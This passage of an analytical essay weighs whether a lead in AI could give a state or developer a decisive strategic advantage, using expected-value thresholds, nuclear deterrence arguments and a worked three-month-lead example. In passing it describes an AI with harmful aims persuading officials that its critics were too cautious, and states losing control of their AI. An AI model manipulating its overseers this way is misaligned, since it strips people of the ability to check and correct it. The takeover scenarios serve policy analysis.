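In both models, a gain in output has strategic value only if it changes the two sides' shares, now or later. Sytsma's equations contain only gaps between the two sides, so they would give the same results if AI made both sides ten times richer. In Davidson's formula, doubling both countries' output leaves their shares the same at first but makes the gap widen sooner. If the countries start with outputs of 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, the ratio of their outputs reaches 6 after 20 years instead of 40.

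A country can therefore become richer while losing the contest. The follower in Davidson's formula nearly doubles its output in 49 years, but its share falls from 33% to 2%. That fall would give it reason to worry about its military security, even if its people were pleased with their new living standards.

The best policy can also depend on whether a government wants prosperity or dominance. Suppose a leader has an output of 60 and the rest of the world has 40. If the leader sells its new technology abroad, its output rises to 90 and everyone else's to 80. If it keeps the technology at home, the outputs rise to only 75 and 45. Selling gives the leader the larger payoff but lowers its share of total output from 60% to 53%. Keeping the technology raises its share to 62.5%, so a government that wanted dominance might not sell.

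### Power can shift before output does

Economic output may be a poor guide to when control changes hands. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come years before AI makes the world economy grow faster, though it could also come later.

AI has to be cheap to replace millions of workers, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for an adviser that could put it in power. To speed up the world economy, companies also have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, which could take longer than winning an election or a war. Governments might keep their best AI secret, so that it affected their military plans long before it affected economic output. And an AI system with harmful aims might need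 only to persuade officials that its critics were too cautious.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas, the Philippines and parts of the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output did not begin to grow much faster until the nineteenth century. He thinks Europe's dominance was already very hard to reverse by 1700.

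That may be hindsight, since by Maddison's estimates China and India together produced nearly half of the world's output in 1700, and Europeans controlled only a few ports in either. A reader also objected that world population suggests growth was already speeding up by then. Kokotajlo accepts that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, since growth will probably speed up there first, but thinks most of his argument still holds. He also warns against relying heavily on historical comparisons.

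GDP might still help set an upper limit. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that an actor with more than half of world output could probably take over by military force alone, even with no special talent for persuasion or strategy. But higher output doesn't lead to victory that reliably, since the side with the larger GDP won only 64% of the disputes in Beckley's data. Kokotajlo would rather list the skills that could give an actor control, such as persuasion and research, and look for a separate measure of each.

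## Which score bears on decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for world domination. Whether win probability or absolute payoff is the better guide to it depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is there one contest whose winner takes control?
2. Can the weaker side decline that contest or delay it?
3. What does the stronger side lose if it fails?
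4. Will the edge last until the contest ends?

If a single contest decides who is in control, win probability is the better score, because the margin of victory doesn't matter. Pizarro's ambush at Cajamarca was close to such a contest, because the Inca empire's officials kept obeying their captured emperor. Most victories are less decisive. If Patel is right that political power depends on authority and trust, a winner whom nobody obeys still has to gain control piece by piece. Absolute payoff is then the better score, because the winner must accumulate enough markets, allies and territory to overpower or outgrow everyone else.

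Win probability is also less useful when the weaker side can refuse to fight. Hannibal would probably have won most of the battles the Romans avoided, but while they waited, the war came to depend on which side had more men and money. If the stronger side can attack without warning, its rival can't refuse, and the relevant score is the probability of winning that fight.

We need both scores to account for the consequences of failure. A 70% chance of success might justify a company's attempt to take over a market, since the company may only lose some money if it fails. The same chance might not justify a state's attempt to disarm a nuclear power, because the state could lose its cities.

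A win probability based on today's edge is misleading if rivals will catch up before the contest ends. A leader with a temporary edge needs to win quickly or gain something it can keep after rivals catch up, such as the energy in space that Davidson imagines a leader claiming.

### How sure an attacker has to be

Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack its rival and take control. Let victory be worth 1, the status quo 0.5 and failure −L. If the attack succeeds with probability p, its expected value is p − (1 − p) × L. This is better than the status quo when

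p > (0.5 + L) / (1 + L).

| Cost of failure, L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 99 | 99.5% |

Compared with the status quo, the attacker gains 0.5 by winning and loses 0.5 + L by failing. When L is 9, the possible loss is 19 times the possible gain, so the attacker needs a better than 95% chance of winning for the attack to have a positive expected gain.

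A state with a 90% chance of winning should therefore attack if L is 1 and hold back if L is 9, assuming it cares only about these outcomes. Its win probability is the same in both cases, so we also need to know what it would gain and lose in absolute terms to tell whether that probability gives it a usable advantage.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives the same kind of threshold for a nuclear first strike. If the prize is V, the damage from failure is D and the attack itself costs I, striking pays when

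p × V − (1 − p) × D − I > 0.

With V = 0.5, D = 0.5 + L and I = 0, this becomes the condition above. The more destructive a failed strike would be, the larger the prize needed to justify striking.

A state can also profit from a high win probability without fighting. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* starts from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that, because war is costly, both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. Suppose the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning the whole of a prize worth 1, but war would cost each side 0.1. The stronger side can expect 0.8 from fighting and the weaker side nothing. If they split the prize 0.9 to 0.1 instead, both do better.

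Such bargains can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if the stronger side can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Delaney thinks the difficulty of making credible promises creates a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

### Nuclear retaliation

*The Manhattan Trap* applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. It supposes that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not start one in which it could lose a major city. A superintelligence that could win the war would therefore not be decisive unless it could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

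The paper adds that the leap in military capability would have to be extremely fast. If it were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or attack the leader's project before it was complete. Secrecy might not help either, because rivals who couldn't keep pace by stealing the leader's research would have more reason to use force.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have turned serious conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which are decided by strength and skill, into auctions, in which the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unattractive. The United States would very likely win a conventional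 war against North Korea, but has been unable to make it give up those weapons.

To escape this limit, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or block those launched. Fearon doubts that AI could do either reliably. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If the rival had 100 launchers and the attacker had an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all of them only 90% of the time, which is too low when L is 9.

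An attacker would also struggle to know its chances of success. To show with 95% confidence that a strike works at least 99.5% of the time, it would need about 600 successful trials in a row. Simulations could supply the trials, but their accuracy would depend on assumptions about where the rival keeps its weapons and how its commanders would react.

The rival can make the task harder too. Fearon suggests decoys, stricter separation of nuclear systems from computer networks, and bombs hidden in advance in the attacker's country. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could move some of its own to Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

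Some of these measures would take a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines, the first of which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast as usual, weapons designers could make a century of progress in that time. Hiding bombs or adding decoys would be quicker, so the defender's safety might depend on having such measures ready before it needed them.

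In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) also doubt that AI would easily defeat nuclear arsenals, which use fairly simple technology and are split between missiles, bombers and submarines. A frightened state could let more officers order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. Either step would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

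Nuclear weapons protect only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with far better AI could win proxy wars even if its rivals kept their nuclear arsenals. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In such a conflict L might be only 0.1, so a 55% chance of success would justify trying. An advantage too small to justify nuclear war could therefore win a series of lesser conflicts. How much power these victories brought would depend on the absolute payoff from each.

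### When waiting is dangerous

The threshold changes if the status quo won't last. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. In that case, China's government might fall, or China might cease to be a great power. If waiting is worth 0 instead of 0.5, attacking pays when

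p > L / (1 + L).

The chance of success needed to justify an attack falls from 75% to 50% when L is 1, but only from 95% to 90% when L is 9, so even a state that expects to lose its independence should hesitate to risk nuclear war. But if waiting would be as bad as a failed attack, any chance of success is enough.

Tan obtains a similar result for a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Suppose the AI works safely with probability 10% and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs both sides 1,000. If it works, whoever deployed it gains 100 and the other side gets nothing. Deployment costs 1. The expected payoffs are

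first to deploy: 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = −891

second: −0.9 × 1,000 = −900.

Each side would rather go first, although both would be far better off if neither deployed. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would lower both payoffs by the same amount and leave the 9-point difference unchanged.

The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and is just as likely to cause it. If the rival would also wait, holding back is worth 0 and deploying is worth −891. Tan also assumes that the winner of the race would dominate the loser completely, so that nuclear retaliation would no longer protect the loser. Fearon argues against that assumption.

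In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Building one is the safer choice. But if an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer. The paper concludes that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other.

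A state that is behind in an AI race might attack before its rival's AI is ready. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly.

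Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes. Two states could therefore each believe they would probably win. If each thought its chance was 80%, at least one would be badly wrong, but both would have reason to attack when L is 1.

### Numbers of weapons

*Against racing to AGI* discusses one reason better AI might not quickly lead to military dominance, even without nuclear weapons. According to the paper, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. They doubt that dominance would come quickly, based on the history of earlier technologies with many uses.

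Suppose an army's strength is the number of its drones multiplied by their quality. Better AI might make each of the leader's drones worth two of its rival's, but if the leader has 100,000 drones and the rival has 300,000, the rival is still stronger. In that case, the leader's absolute output matters more than its lead in design.

America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, gives this view some support. The United States had the most powerful weapon yet made, but the Soviet Union kept its hold on eastern Europe. One reason was that the United States had few bombs, only about 13 in 1947. Another was political restraint, so the case doesn't show how a more ruthless government would have fared.

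*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether anyone could get far enough ahead of their rivals to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If AI improved itself quickly, the gap might grow, but so would the risk that the leader lost control of its AI. If that happened, no state would have a decisive strategic advantage, however capable the AI was. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise treat keeping a lead in AI and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges.

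### Slightly better predictions

Under the demanding definition in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018), an agent has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents.

If several agents control similar amounts of energy and material, the one that best predicts the others has an edge. But looking further ahead can quickly increase the computing required. In a game with 30 possible moves per turn, checking every line one move deeper takes 30 times as much computing, and two moves deeper takes 900 times as much. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that a slight lead in prediction is not enough.

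This conclusion fits Takahashi's definition better than an ordinary contest. A chess player who sees two moves further than an otherwise equal opponent usually wins. A large increase in computing can therefore add only a little foresight and still raise the win probability a lot. Whether that is enough to take control depends on the consequences of losing and on how well the opponent can hide its plans.

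Takahashi also describes how an agent could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose an agent gets ahead by luck and its rivals need a year to catch up. If it gains most of the world's computing power in that year, its rivals may be unable to compete even after matching its software. Takahashi calls this a "frozen accident", meaning a chance event with lasting effects. The size of the original lead matters less here than how much the leader can acquire and hold before the others catch up.

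### The case that a small lead is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be completely decisive. If AI improves itself rapidly, he thinks a few months could be enough.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, and the American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He stresses that the coalition did this with better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, not with technology that would have seemed miraculous.

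He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, about the coalition's lead over Iraq. Robot factories could then build the better weapons in huge numbers, which would also address Ding and Dafoe's objection.

Aschenbrenner thinks this advantage would extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If he is right, the leader could attack with little fear of retaliation, so L would be small.

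At ten times the usual speed, three months equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress, so Aschenbrenner's case for a lead of months relies on something faster. He suggests that a few months could separate AI about as capable as people from AI far more capable, and that the better AI could shut down a rival's military by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* supports part of this. It estimates that AI software is probably improving fast enough for automated research to speed itself up. The first systems that can do all AI research might then create dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also accepts that the first superintelligence might provide a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every defence.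 It quotes a report comparing sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

Hacking is the most plausible way for a short lead to be decisive, because it needs no new factories and the attacker might finish before the victim could respond. Fearon accepts that AI might disable a rival's communications but expects the effect to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered, and would need to know that it had reached every system that could launch a missile.

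The coalition's one-sided victory in the Gulf War is weaker evidence about world domination than about winning battles. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and much of its army was in open desert, where it could not easily hide. The coalition aimed to free Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, so the war doesn't show whether the coalition could have controlled Iraq without unacceptable losses.

### A three-month lead

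To see how these arguments fit together, suppose an AI developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to make the calculation easy to follow.

- The developers are in two nuclear-armed states with equal resources, and each makes its AI available to its own government.
- The rival makes the same progress three months later, and both states take equally long to turn new AI into weapons.
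- AI makes military technology advance ten times as fast as usual.
- Between equal states, a technological lead equivalent to 25 years of ordinary progress gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in a war without nuclear weapons. Each year of lead multiplies the odds by the same factor.
- The leader has a 50% chance of disabling all the rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them, whatever happens in the rest of the war.
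- Success requires both winning the war and disabling the weapons, and gives the leader control. The rival can't delay the war, and L is 9.
- The two developers together sell $200 billion of AI services a year. They would have equal sales if they were level, but the leader makes 80% of the sales while it is ahead.

The leader gains 30% of $200 billion in commercial revenue, or $60 billion a year. That is a large sum for a company but only about 0.05% of a world output of $120 trillion. It would not by itself let the developer or its country outgrow everyone else, unless the lead compounded as in Sytsma's model.

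In a war, the three-month lead equals 2.5 years of ordinary progress. That is a tenth of 25 years, so the odds are the tenth root of 1,000, or about 2 to 1. The leader would have a 67% chance of winning a war without nuclear weapons. Its chance of also disabling the rival's nuclear weapons is half that, or 33%, far below the 95% it needs. The expected value of attacking is 0.33 × 1 − 0.67 × 9, or about −5.7, compared with 0.5 for not attacking. The leader is ahead on both scores but does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

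The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. Each row starts again from the original ones.

| What changes | Chance of success | Chance needed | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 95% | No |
| Theft cuts the lead to one month | 28% | 95% | No |
| Technology advances 100 times as fast as usual | 50% | 95% | No |
| The leader has a 99% chance of disabling the nuclear weapons | 66% | 95% | No |
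| Technology advances 100 times as fast, and the leader has a 99% chance of disabling the nuclear weapons | 99% | 95% | Yes |
| The rival has no nuclear weapons, and L is 0.2 | 67% | 58% | Yes |

If technology advances 100 times as fast, three months are equivalent to the full 25 years. The leader is then almost certain to win a war without nuclear weapons, but it still has only a 50% chance of preventing retaliation. Aschenbrenner would probably say that such fast progress would also make the nuclear weapons easy to find, and the row with both changes covers that case. Fearon would say that no attacker could be confident of the 99%.

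The commercial gain depends much less on the speed of progress. Even if the leader took all of its rival's sales, its gain would rise only from $60 billion to $100 billion a year, unless better AI also enlarged the market.

The example also assumes that defeating one state is enough for control. There are nine nuclear-armed states, so a leader that was one of them might have to disarm the other eight. With an independent 99% chance of disarming each one, it would have about a 92% chance of disarming all eight. Unless some of them were its allies, attacking would again not be worthwhile.
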